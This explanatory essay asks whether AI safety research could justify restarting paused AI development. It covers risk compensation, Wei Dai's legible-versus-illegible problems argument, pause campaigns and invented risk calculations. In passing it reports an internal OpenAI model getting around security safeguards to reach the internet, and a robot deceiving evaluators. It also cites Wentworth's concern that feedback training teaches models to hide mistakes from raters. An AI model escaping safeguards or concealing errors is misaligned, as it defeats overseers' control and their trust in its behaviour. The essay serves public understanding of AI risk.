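# Could AI safety research be used to justify resuming AI development?

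## What is the worry that safety research could restart AI development?

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems could do. It includes making systems follow their developers' intentions, testing them for dangerous abilities, monitoring them in use and containing them when they misbehave. Most people who fear powerful AI want more of this research. Some also want companies to stop or slow development in the meantime, and safety research can make that harder to sustain. A company, regulator or legislature that restricts AI development because it looks dangerous may lift those restrictions once researchers report progress. If the progress is smaller than it looks, or covers only part of the danger, the research could help cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

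This worry was mostly theoretical for several years. It became practical in 2026 because leading companies began to delay training new models on safety grounds, so they had to decide when to start again.

### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers and users mostly want the same thing, since a company that sells a chatbot wants it to be helpful. *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), explains that developers' and users' aims conflict when a user wants help with something like a biological weapon and the developer wants the system to refuse.

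A pause is a halt to some defined part of AI development, by one company, by several or by law. It matters which part is halted, because a company can stop training its next model and still sell the current one. Pacing is a milder measure that slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

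A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it applies only to that use. For example, a sound case for letting a model answer customers' questions does not support letting the same model help build its successor.

### Moral hazard, risk compensation and rationalisation

People often call the whole worry "moral hazard", but this term from economics fits it only partly. Strictly, moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else would bear the loss. For example, a shopkeeper who knows the shop's wiring is old might put off calling an electrician after getting full fire insurance, because the insurer would pay for a fire. The shopkeeper doesn't think a fire is any less likely than before.

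If the shopkeeper had a sprinkler system instead of insurance, they might feel safer and start to keep paint thinner in the back room. This is risk compensation, which means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. The shopkeeper would still bear the loss from a fire. The choice may be sensible if the sprinklers work as well as the shopkeeper believes and the extra stock is worth the remaining risk. It goes wrong if the shopkeeper overrates the sprinklers, or if a fire would spread to the neighbours.

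Rationalisation can look the same from outside. In this case, the shopkeeper had decided to store the paint thinner anyway, and mentions the sprinklers only when an inspector objects. Without sprinklers, the shopkeeper would still store the cans and would give the inspector a different excuse.

The AI argument is mainly about risk compensation, in which decision-makers relax because the danger seems smaller. Strict moral hazard explains why their relaxing may be bad for everyone else. Guest and colleagues combine the two in what they call the "dangerous valley". Their argument concerns a system that would earn its developer a great deal but might cause a catastrophe. If the system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer will not release it, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, the developer releases it and little harm is likely. Between these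 extremes, the risk is low enough for the developer to accept but still too high for society, because a company may keep much of the profit without bearing an equal share of the damage. Safety research does not create this mismatch, but alignment work that brings a system into this range, and no further, makes catastrophe more likely.

A company that cites safety research when it resumes training may be rationalising. If it would have resumed regardless, the research did not cause the restart, and withholding the results would have changed only the company's public justification. But the excuse may still persuade directors, regulators or voters who have the power to hold the company back, and make them less cautious. A public statement that cites safety work is therefore weak evidence that the work caused the restart. It also matters whether anyone would have stopped the company if the work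 had not existed.

### The argument in four steps

1. A safety result appears. Researchers produce a method, a test or a finding that makes some AI systems safer, or seems to.
2. Perceived risk falls. Company heads, regulators, legislators or the public come to think the danger smaller than they did.
3. Someone lifts a restraint. A company restarts a training run, for instance, or a legislator drops a bill.
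4. The danger that this lets in exceeds the danger that the result took away.

The first step can happen even when the research result is true, useful and honestly reported. The second can happen even when a developer in the dangerous valley judges the risk quite accurately, because the developer may accept it. Mistakes make matters worse, and Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which alignment work could produce a false sense of security. A system may only appear to be aligned. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, and the human evaluators took this for success. A fix may also be narrower than it sounds. For example, a model that no longer gives advice on weaponising viruses might still give it on other pathogens.

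A method may also work on present systems and fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine, which was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have corrected this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft failed to do so. The chatbot's misbehaviour did little damage and alerted many people to the problem, and the technique would not necessarily have worked on more capable systems. This is conjecture, and one could as easily guess that a better-behaved Bing would have made no difference to anyone's policy.

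Step three seems the weakest. It requires that something is restraining AI development and that this restraint depends on how dangerous AI looks. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, relies on a similar premise in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* to argue that solving the problems leaders can see brings deployment forward. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Where these pressures determine whether development continues, there is little restraint for a safety result to remove.

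The fourth step is easy to misread, and some invented figures help. Say that a model would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe if a company ran it, and that a pause keeps the company from running it. Researchers bring the figure down to 4%. The company announces, truthfully, that they have cut the danger by more than half, and gets permission to go ahead. The risk from this model has in fact gone up, from about zero to 4%, because the six points that the researchers removed belonged to a model nobody was running. Had the company been going to run it in any case, the same research would have brought the risk down from 10% to 4%, a plain gain. So the argument turns on what would have happened without the result. (The figures leave out whatever good the model might do, and any danger that builds up elsewhere during the pause.)

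These concerns are not an argument against alignment research as such. Guest and colleagues, who describe the mechanism in more detail than most, expect that society can limit these problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. But they reason about incentives and do not measure how often anyone has lifted a restraint because of a safety result.

### Similar complaints

A common complaint is that safety research itself makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is used to train models to decline harmful requests, but it has also made them better at writing summaries. More useful models bring in more money, which pays for developing stronger ones. Guest and colleagues also mention a team whose work on letting models handle longer texts drew on interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. They doubt that such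 accidental insights matter much, given how many people are trying to advance capabilities on purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concludes that safety research must improve safety relative to general capabilities, not just raise a safety score.

The objection that safety research advances capabilities would hold even if no decision-maker became less cautious. The worry about resuming development is different because it can apply to research that adds nothing to capabilities. A board might restart a training run because of results from a purely diagnostic tool, even if the tool made no model more capable. Choosing research that doesn't advance capabilities therefore answers only the first objection.

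Another complaint is that companies pass off ordinary product work as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, by reporting safety scores that tend to rise as models become more capable. It adds that people often assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Mislabeled work can set off the four steps, and Guest and colleagues count it among the sources of false security, but exposing every false label would not change the argument about genuine results.

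*AI Safety* (2024) makes a related philosophical argument. It describes a rock climber who is bound to fall, and whose chalk only lets her climb higher first. Similarly, a safety measure might postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to do more damage. In this argument, the harm comes from the delay and doesn't depend on anyone lifting a pause on AI development.

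### What "resuming" covers

Much of the discussion concerns deployment, the release of a finished model. Guest and colleagues point out that the dangerous valley also exists for decisions about whether to start or continue a training run, because a sufficiently capable model might do harm before its release. "Resuming" therefore covers both training and deployment.

The clearest case is the end of an actual pause, when a company has to explain why it is resuming development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

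A company can also cancel a planned pause before it begins. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists companies' promises to pause. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop or halt development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. In a letter to the heads of the three companies, Sanders noted that OpenAI had promised to halt until strong safeguards were in place, and argued that it was time to do so. Under such a promise, a company can use a safety result to justify never pausing at all. Since no training run stops or restarts, outsiders may never learn that the company considered a pause.

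OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes a similar rule for the industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a developer who could not show the safeguards would have to stop. But the rule depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient", and on the safety research that developers would offer as proof.

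The third form is using safety research to argue against a pause that has only been proposed. Reassuring results might persuade legislators that a licensing law or a moratorium is unnecessary. This is probably the hardest form to detect, because bills fail for many reasons and a pause that never begins has no restart date to examine.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No general pause on AI development is in force, and American public authorities have imposed only temporary state and local pauses on data centres. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) called on September 3 for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defines as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. Under the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that day, the pause would last until a new federal regulator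 had set safety rules. Sanders urged Congress to act again in a recent Senate speech, Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Company leaders support pacing development instead. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. On September 12, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to do it without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model until at least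 January, Lotz reports. OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

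## How could solving some safety problems bring dangerous AI closer?

In November 2025, Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that some safety problems hold back the release of dangerous AI, and that solving those can leave too little time to solve the rest. Dai was trying to explain why it had felt bad to learn that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said that more philosophers should do such work.

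Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI while it is unsolved. A problem is illegible if they do not understand or notice it, perhaps because it is obscure or in a common blind spot, so that it does not hold them back. Legibility is really a matter of degree, as Dai admits, but two categories are enough to state the argument:

1. Leaders hold back a dangerous AI while legible problems remain open.
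2. Solving the legible problems therefore brings its release forward.
3. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems before the release.

Suppose, for example, that a company won't release a powerful model until researchers stop it from helping people make biological weapons, which would take them two years. The model also gradually persuades users to adopt its opinions. The company's directors don't know about this second problem, and a small group elsewhere needs eighteen months to fix it. If the release is two years away, both problems are fixed in time. But if many new researchers join and solve the weapons problem in one year, the company releases the model a year earlier, before the persuasion problem is fixed.

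It matters that the small group needs eighteen months. If it needed only six, the early release would do no harm. If it needed ten years, it would miss the release date either way, and the new researchers would only bring the harm forward by a year. So the argument has an unstated fourth premise, that people would have used the extra time well.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. But making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders who understand the problem will wait for a solution. The value of a research project can therefore change while it is under way. Once a team has drawn attention to a problem that nobody in power had noticed, further work on solving it brings the release closer if other problems are still hidden, and Dai thinks the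 team should then move to something else.

### Examples of legible and illegible problems

Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists on demand and one that announces a wish to wipe out humanity. Most AI companies would not release either. Dai suggests that at Elon Musk's xAI, the problem most likely to delay a release is "wokeness". A problem is therefore legible if it would actually delay a release, even if it isn't especially dangerous.

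Illegible problems are harder to illustrate. Dai at first gave no examples, expecting that most readers would fail to understand a real one or would dismiss it. After many readers asked, Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which includes the following:

- AI systems might manipulate people, intentionally or not.
- People who gain enormous power through AI, over a space colony for instance, might be corrupted by it, or might turn out to have had bad values all along.
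- Human morality may owe a lot to competition for status, which amplifies arbitrary parts of what people value. Dai calls this idea "morality is scary", because an AI that carried out such values could produce frightening results.
- Advanced AI systems might coordinate so well that ever larger organisations outcompete small ones, which would concentrate wealth and power.
- Attack may be easier than defence, in which case a strategy of developing defensive technology first would achieve less than its supporters hope.

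Several of these problems would remain even if alignment succeeded completely. An AI that reliably did what its owner intended might give the owner power, and would do nothing to stop that power from corrupting them. This is why Dai worries about even a genuine alignment breakthrough. Leaders who thought AI was dangerous only if it disobeyed would see no further reason to wait.

A problem can also be legible to some people but not to others. Readers of Dai's essay pointed out that many specialists already understand the danger of an AI takeover well enough to oppose building systems that pose it, while most voters and politicians do not. These readers disagreed about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their societies as AI takes over more of the work. Some find this danger obvious, and others think it disappears once AI systems are aligned. Dai's argument depends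 on whether problems are legible to the people who can delay a release. Dai doubts that even a very large effort could make every problem on the list legible to them, and suggests telling them plainly that there are probably problems they cannot see.

### Would leaders hold back?

The first premise has drawn the most criticism. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* called it the "halt assumption", meaning that decision-makers would stop or wait if they saw that safety problems remained unsolved. The reader doubted this because alignment was plainly unsolved and nobody important was trying to halt anything. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

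Other readers gave reasons to expect developers to keep deploying AI systems with unsolved safety problems. Software companies have long used their first customers as testers, because they can release fixes later. People with enough at stake can miss a problem that is easy to understand. One reader thought competition would push leaders to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

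Most of this evidence comes from current products, which, as another reader replied, aren't that dangerous. They could embarrass a company or hurt some of its users, but could not cause a global catastrophe. A company that tolerates an offensive chatbot might still balk at a system that its staff thought could escape their control. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some support to the assumption that companies would halt. But these are delays of months, and neither company has promised to wait until alignment is solved.

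Some readers doubt that legible problems stop anyone from deploying AI. Dai replies that they can replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment", and the conclusion still follows for whatever problems fit that description. But the argument may then apply to very few problems. One reader considered the case of Carlsmith, whose work at Anthropic would include its model spec, a document setting out how a model should behave. The reader argued that Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to slow down because its spec was mediocre, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec. If that is right, Dai's argument gives no reason to avoid this work, and Dai's original unease was misplaced. The argument has to be made separately for each problem and company, by asking what the company would do if the problem stayed unsolved.

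An older version of the worry does not assume that company leaders are cautious. Badly behaved products do not sell, so a household robot that cleans well but occasionally kills a baby is worthless even to a reckless maker. Research that fixes the robot makes it profitable, and the profits encourage the maker to build something more powerful. Whether this ends badly depends largely on how AI systems fail. If they fail by degrees, any safety research makes the eventual failure somewhat less harmful. If they behave well up to some level of ability and then fail catastrophically, fixing the small failures mostly helps the maker reach that level. In this version, customers hold back development, and they may be more dependable than company directors. However, they respond only to faults that they can see and that affect them.

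### Is the research to blame?

Some people are suspicious of the second premise, that solving legible problems brings the release forward, even if they accept the first. The alignment researcher John Wentworth recognised a familiar pattern in it: someone proposes a clear improvement, someone else predicts that people will respond badly, and the improvement doesn't happen. In the discussion below Dai's essay, Wentworth gave the standard reply, "good things are good", without fully endorsing it. Wentworth added that a more sophisticated reply is to solve the actual problem, which is the bad response.

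Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could defend themselves in the same way, since they also believe they are making something good and rely on others not to release it before it is safe. Wentworth saw a difference, because capabilities research directly involves building a dangerous thing, whatever anyone does next. Dai replied that purely theoretical advances don't involve building anything, and that even a finished system causes a disaster only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

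Dai seems right that the slogan is too broad. If a researcher can predict that others will overreact to a result, the harm is just as bad even if those others are entirely at fault. But Wentworth's second reply is a good one when the overreaction is easy to correct. In the earlier example, a company has stopped its model from helping with biological weapons. If someone can explain the model's other bad habit to the directors in an afternoon, then solving the weapons problem and giving the explanation is clearly better than leaving the weapons problem alone. Dai's case is strongest for problems that are hard to explain, and the examples on the follow-up list were chosen partly for that reason.

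The premise also covers only research that succeeds in solving a problem, and much safety research tries to expose problems instead. Researchers keep finding new ways to "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their rules, and one reader argued that a long record of failed defences would support a more cautious policy. Tests that uncover a dangerous ability can also support caution. Such work makes problems more legible, as Dai wants, although people would normally group it with the research that Dai criticises.

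### Would the extra time help?

Even if safety research does bring a release forward, the lost time matters only if people would have used it to solve illegible problems. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has defended that technique by arguing, in Dai's restatement, that researchers sometimes have to solve more legible problems before they can solve less legible ones. One example is "scalable alignment", which means finding methods that keep working when AI systems become too capable for people to supervise directly. Few leaders would delay a product over this problem today, but researchers may have to learn how to align current models before they can make progress on it. Training from human feedback gives them the knowledge and skills to do so.

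Engineers often solve hard problems by building on solutions to easier ones. Landing a rocket on a barge, for example, required automatic controllers that earlier engineers had developed for easier tasks. If AI safety works the same way, refusing to work on today's models would delay both the release and the solution to the harder problem, and might gain nothing.

Dai questions the details of this dependency and doubts that existing approaches to scalable alignment are very promising. Dai also asks whether some problems are even less legible than scalable alignment and would be safer and more valuable to work on. This question does not refute Christiano's argument. Experience with current models might be necessary for scalable alignment but useless for understanding how power corrupts people, so the prerequisite argument could justify some legible work without applying to the other problems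 on Dai's list.

A different reply is that hidden problems will become visible anyway. ChatGPT made many people take AI seriously, and reports of users developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots alerted them to a harm that few had expected. If the faults of stronger systems also become obvious, researchers need not spend much effort persuading leaders in advance, and should have solutions ready for when leaders want them. One reader found this approach in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems. On that reader's interpretation, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are neglecting now but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI.

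The reply works best for faults that show up in ordinary use while there is still time to correct them. A chatbot that encourages delusions, for example, leaves evidence in its conversations. But a gradual loss of human control might happen without any single event that reveals it, and some dangers will not exist until more capable systems do. The two sides mostly disagree about which problems will become obvious, and when.

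Legible problems are also often easier to solve. Researchers can train a small model to deceive people and then test ways of detecting the deception, but they can't do this with a danger that nobody knows how to demonstrate. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* therefore argued that the best time to work on a catastrophic risk is probably just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when the risk is most visible. Dai's comparison assumes that the two kinds of problem are equally easy to solve, and they usually are not. An extra year for a problem that nobody knows how to study may be worth less than a month of work on one that people can test.

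One reader suggested that some of the illegible problems might be able to wait. If the first very powerful AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, humanity could answer the hard philosophical questions afterwards. Dai replied by pointing to the "morality is scary" problem, and the reader conceded that there was a difficulty. Someone would have to decide when and how to correct the AI, and public pressure might replace good answers with bad ones. Waiting is safe only if the people in charge of the AI remain trustworthy, and Dai's list gives reasons to doubt that they will.

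### Can a repair make things worse?

In a comment on Dai's essay, Wentworth worried that the methods people use to fix legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. His central example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. He does not worry much about false confidence.

When people rate a model's answers, training makes the kinds of mistakes they catch rarer but does nothing about mistakes too subtle for them to notice. An answer that hides its mistakes well also gets a better rating than one whose mistakes are visible, so over many rounds the model may learn to conceal mistakes as well as avoid them. The robot that only seemed to grasp its object had learned something similar.

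Unlike Dai's argument, Wentworth's doesn't depend on a pause, an impatient company or a mistaken politician, because the finished model would be more dangerous even if everyone waited just as long. Someone who fears an early release might try to persuade leaders to wait, but Wentworth's worry is a reason to choose methods that address the cause of a fault instead of its visible signs.

It is unclear how often repairs have this effect. Fixing a fault that people understand need not create or worsen one that they don't. Some people therefore overstate the claim when they argue that fixing the manageable failures of today's AI will push the remaining ones beyond anyone's ability to understand. Wentworth's claim is about particular methods, and researchers would have to test it for each one.

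### Stop, redirect or carry on

People who accept some version of the argument draw very different practical conclusions from it.

The most radical view is that researchers should stop doing safety research, or at least keep it private. Supporters argued in 2024 that AI was failing in obvious and manageable ways, and that safety researchers were doing companies a huge economic service by removing these failures. Without that help, they said, capabilities would advance somewhat more slowly, and the public would see the harms of AI while they were still small enough to manage. They also thought it naive to believe that people could make a superintelligence safe by fixing it bit by bit.

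However, companies need much of this research for their own reasons. Customers want predictable products, so if independent researchers stopped, companies would still pay their own staff for the reassuring work of making models polite and reliable. The main loss would be work that no company has a reason to fund. Many people who sympathise with the proposal would therefore limit it to research on current systems.

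Critics also make an argument based on the number of researchers. Suppose ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on making it safe. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities work, they would speed it up by a tenth at most, and nobody would be left working on safety. This is a fair answer to the complaint that safety research adds to capabilities, but a weaker answer to Dai, because a single reassuring result could bring a release date forward however few people produced it.

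A narrower form of stopping is to stay out of the AI companies. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, applies this to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ellen argues that safety methods cannot keep up with increasingly complex models, that the results help companies build and sell more products, and that managers under competitive pressure can move researchers to other work. Ellen adds that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers. Ellen believes that research inside the companies raises perceived safety much more than actual safety, and that society will let a company keep expanding as long as it looks safe.

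Ellen's conclusion depends on two uncertain claims. The first is that safety teams make no real progress, which would make almost any reassurance they provide false. Many researchers, however, expect at least some of their methods to work for long enough to be useful. The second is that the quality of the research affects a company's image. Investors and regulators can rarely tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one, so if good researchers stayed away, the company might become less safe without looking any less safe. A team that monitors dangerous abilities could also alarm outsiders when it finds one, though Ellen is sceptical of this because a company can present such a team as proof of how powerful its models are.

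The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at these companies, disagreed with Ellen, saying that working there could be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. Others argued that turning down such a job only makes room for someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. Ellen replied that this treats the choice as purely individual, and that a whole community might begin to oppose what the companies were doing if respected organisations openly stopped recommending these jobs. That could be true, but it is an argument for a public boycott and gives little support to one researcher who quietly declines an offer.

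Dai wants to redirect safety research rather than stop it. Dai considers making illegible problems legible the most valuable work, ahead of trying to solve either kind. People doing this work could still join AI companies. When a reader suggested studying illegible problems and then joining Anthropic to explain them to its employees, Dai agreed and hoped that Carlsmith would do more of this.

Redirecting researchers toward obscure problems also carries a risk. A problem may be obscure because it is difficult or because it is unimportant, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Funders face this difficulty when asked to support work they don't understand. The reader who named the halt assumption said Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work and into "fruitless navel-gazing" if leaders ignore legible problems anyway and the legible problems are mostly the important ones.

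People who want safety research to continue accept that it could backfire, but think the alternatives are worse. Their better argument is that somebody will probably build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. If so, stopping their work would cause little delay, and the AI would arrive with less safety research behind it. Some also argue that society should keep research programmes going while it finds out whether they help, because a programme is easier to stop than to start. But stopping is often harder, because people who earn their living from a programme will defend it, especially if outsiders cannot easily judge its results.

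Of the three conclusions, stopping safety research depends on the most assumptions. It makes sense only if leaders are waiting for solutions, most safety research is of the kind they are waiting for, and companies would not quickly do the work themselves. Redirecting some effort to neglected problems is easier to defend, because if those problems are real, the work is useful even if leaders aren't waiting for any solutions. How far to go depends on the size of the risks on each side, and these arguments include no estimates of them.

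### PauseAI's position

PauseAI and PauseAI US are the campaigners with the most obvious reason to fear research that reassures people about AI, but neither has called for an end to it. PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI US has the same aim but is a separate organisation with different leaders, and the two have expressed somewhat different attitudes to technical work.

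PauseAI's *Core Positions* describes alignment as an unsolved problem that "will very likely not be solved within the next decade". Since AI smarter than people could arrive in that time, PauseAI concludes that society must explicitly decide whether to build it. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, development could resume only once people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists its activities as growing the movement, protesting, lobbying and informing the public. It does not list technical research, although PauseAI's condition for ending a pause could hardly be met without it.

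PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a lasting pause needs public demand, agreement among experts and a ready-to-use technical and legal framework, including ways to check compliance. They expect PauseAI to supply the public demand and leave the rest mostly to others. In the discussion of the piece, a PauseAI organiser told a technical safety researcher that the group's meetings with politicians "could not work" without such research to point to. These campaigners see research that reveals danger as part of the case for a pause.

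They do, however, put campaigning first. In *Explaining the Joke*, a PauseAI member who started out in alignment, and found some of its ideas impressive, concluded that alignment depends on policy and that policy depends on mass mobilisation. During a surge of public interest in summer 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, urged people who work in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact politicians and journalists, who wanted to speak about AI but knew they lacked the technical knowledge. Fournes was judging how best to use a brief opportunity, and did not suggest that the researchers' usual work was harmful.

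PauseAI US is warier. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of its Washington conference, volunteers learned two talking points. One was "We cautiously support some technical safety work", and the other was that PauseAI does not work with the AI companies, because industry too easily captures people on the inside. The attendee understood the caution to come from concerns that some work called safety really advances capabilities, and that some depends so heavily on the companies for computing power and model access that they can influence it. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, goes further in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* and expects that "the only meaningful technical safety work" will come after a pause in capabilities, backed by real outside regulation.

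A critic responded that even the attendee's cautious support for alignment research was far too grudging. The critic argued that only an international agreement could produce a pause, not a few worried people leaving the field. Since better computer chips make powerful AI easier to build every year, the critic thought researchers should meanwhile pursue anything that might advance alignment. The attendee replied that much alignment research seems worth its downsides, including most work on understanding what happens inside models, but that attempts to automate AI research do not.

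Dai's argument exposes a weakness in campaigns that rely mainly on alignment being unsolved. Dai criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that now campaigns against building superintelligence, on these grounds. If someone announced an alignment breakthrough, the public and policymakers might see no remaining reason to hold back, even though many other problems were still unsolved. PauseAI is partly protected because it also demands democratic control, which a technical result could not provide. But the public case in its *Core Positions* relies heavily on the forecast that alignment will take more than a decade, and an earlier convincing result would weaken that case.

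## When does safety research raise the total risk, and when does it lower it?

Safety research can make each use of AI less dangerous and still increase the total danger, if companies respond by doing much more with AI. The simplest model is:

total risk = exposure × risk per unit of exposure

Exposure is the amount of dangerous activity, such as the number of powerful models that companies train or the months for which they run them. Say that companies plan ten training runs, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk is about 10%. Research then halves the risk of each run. If companies respond by carrying out fifteen runs, the total still falls, to about 7.5%. If they carry out thirty, it rises to about 15%. A safety gain backfires only if exposure grows by a larger factor than the unit risk falls, which here means that the number of runs must more than double.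 (Multiplying like this is accurate only when the risks are small.)

Large safety gains are therefore harder to cancel than small ones, and nothing cancels a safety gain if exposure can't grow. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research but develops new capabilities on the original schedule. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The extra safety research cuts a 75% risk of catastrophe in this period to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received. The 75% is a judgement, not a measurement, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

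Training exposes people to no risk during a pause, so any restart raises the risk compared with a pause that never ends, however good the research behind it. But most pauses do end, so it is fairer to compare the risk of restarting with the risk people would have faced later.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A new model has two independent problems. The legible problem has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and company leaders might delay the model until they solve it. The illegible problem has a 20% chance of causing one. The chance of escaping both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so building the model now carries a 44% risk of catastrophe.

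Researchers then cut the risk from the legible problem to 5%. The total falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%, and the leaders go ahead.

Suppose that without the research, the leaders would have waited with probability q, and later built the model at a risk of 10%. Otherwise they would have built it at once, at 44%. The expected risk without the research is:

0.10q + 0.44(1 − q) = 0.44 − 0.34q

With the research, the total risk is 24%. The research therefore raises the risk only if q, the chance that the leaders would wait without it, is greater than 0.20/0.34, or about 59%. If q is 90%, the research raises the risk from about 13% to 24%. If q is 30%, the research lowers the risk from about 34% to 24%.

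The fraction compares two ways of making the model safer. The research takes 20 percentage points off the risk of building it, and waiting would have taken off 34. If waiting would have achieved less, the leaders must have been more likely to wait for the research to do harm:

| Risk when the wait ends | One way to reach it | Research raises the risk if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Both problems completely solved | 45% |
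| 10% | Legible risk cut to 5%, illegible risk to about 5% | 59% |
| 20% | Legible risk cut to 5%, illegible risk to about 16% | 83% |
| 24% or more | Legible risk cut to 5% at best, no progress on the illegible problem | Never |

In this example, Dai's argument depends on people achieving a lot in the extra time. To bring the risk down to 10%, they would have to solve most of a problem that nobody in charge had noticed when the wait began. If they only found the same fix for the legible problem, the risk would be 24% at the end of the wait, and finding the fix early would have done no harm.

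The length of the delay also matters. Leaders may readily agree to wait three months, which makes q high, but three months may barely change the risk. They are less likely to accept five years. Research backfires only if the pauses would have been long enough, and people would have used them well enough, to reduce the risk more than the research did. Evidence that companies sometimes pause is not enough to show this.

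Research is most likely to backfire when it does just enough to satisfy the leaders. If they had gone ahead after researchers cut the legible risk only to 15%, the total risk would be 32%, and the break-even value of q would fall from 59% to about 35%, assuming waiting still led to a risk of 10%. A larger illegible risk has a similar effect. If it were 40% instead of 20%, the original research would reduce the total from 58% to 43%, and the break-even value would be about 31%.

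### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the research decides whether the leaders go ahead, and that they always do once they have it. If they would sometimes wait even with the research, and waiting would make the model safer still, the research looks better than the example suggests. The example also assumes the two problems are independent, although a fix for one might help with the other or, as Wentworth fears, make it worse.

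Waiting may also be dangerous, because the company usually keeps running its current model and a less careful rival may catch up. The example accounts for these dangers only if the 10% includes them.

The least certain figure is the benefit of waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In one scenario, a company must make its final model about 57 times less dangerous to stay within a limit on monthly risk. If it devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need at least 17 months. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the company would need more than 34 months, but it has at most 30 before a rival might overtake it. Any confident claim about whether waiting would bring the risk down to 10% therefore rests on a guess about how productive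 safety research is.

The example also ignores what people would gain from having powerful AI sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Considering only people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that advanced AI might also protect people from other threats to humanity, such as biological and nuclear weapons. This protection belongs in the risk calculation because people remain exposed to those threats while they wait for it.

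So research could raise the risk of catastrophe and still leave living people better off on average. Whether that benefit would justify the added risk depends partly on how much weight future generations deserve. In a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the analysis does not cover the best timing for minimising existential risk. Most people who worry that safety research will backfire want to minimise that risk.

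### Companies that are already racing

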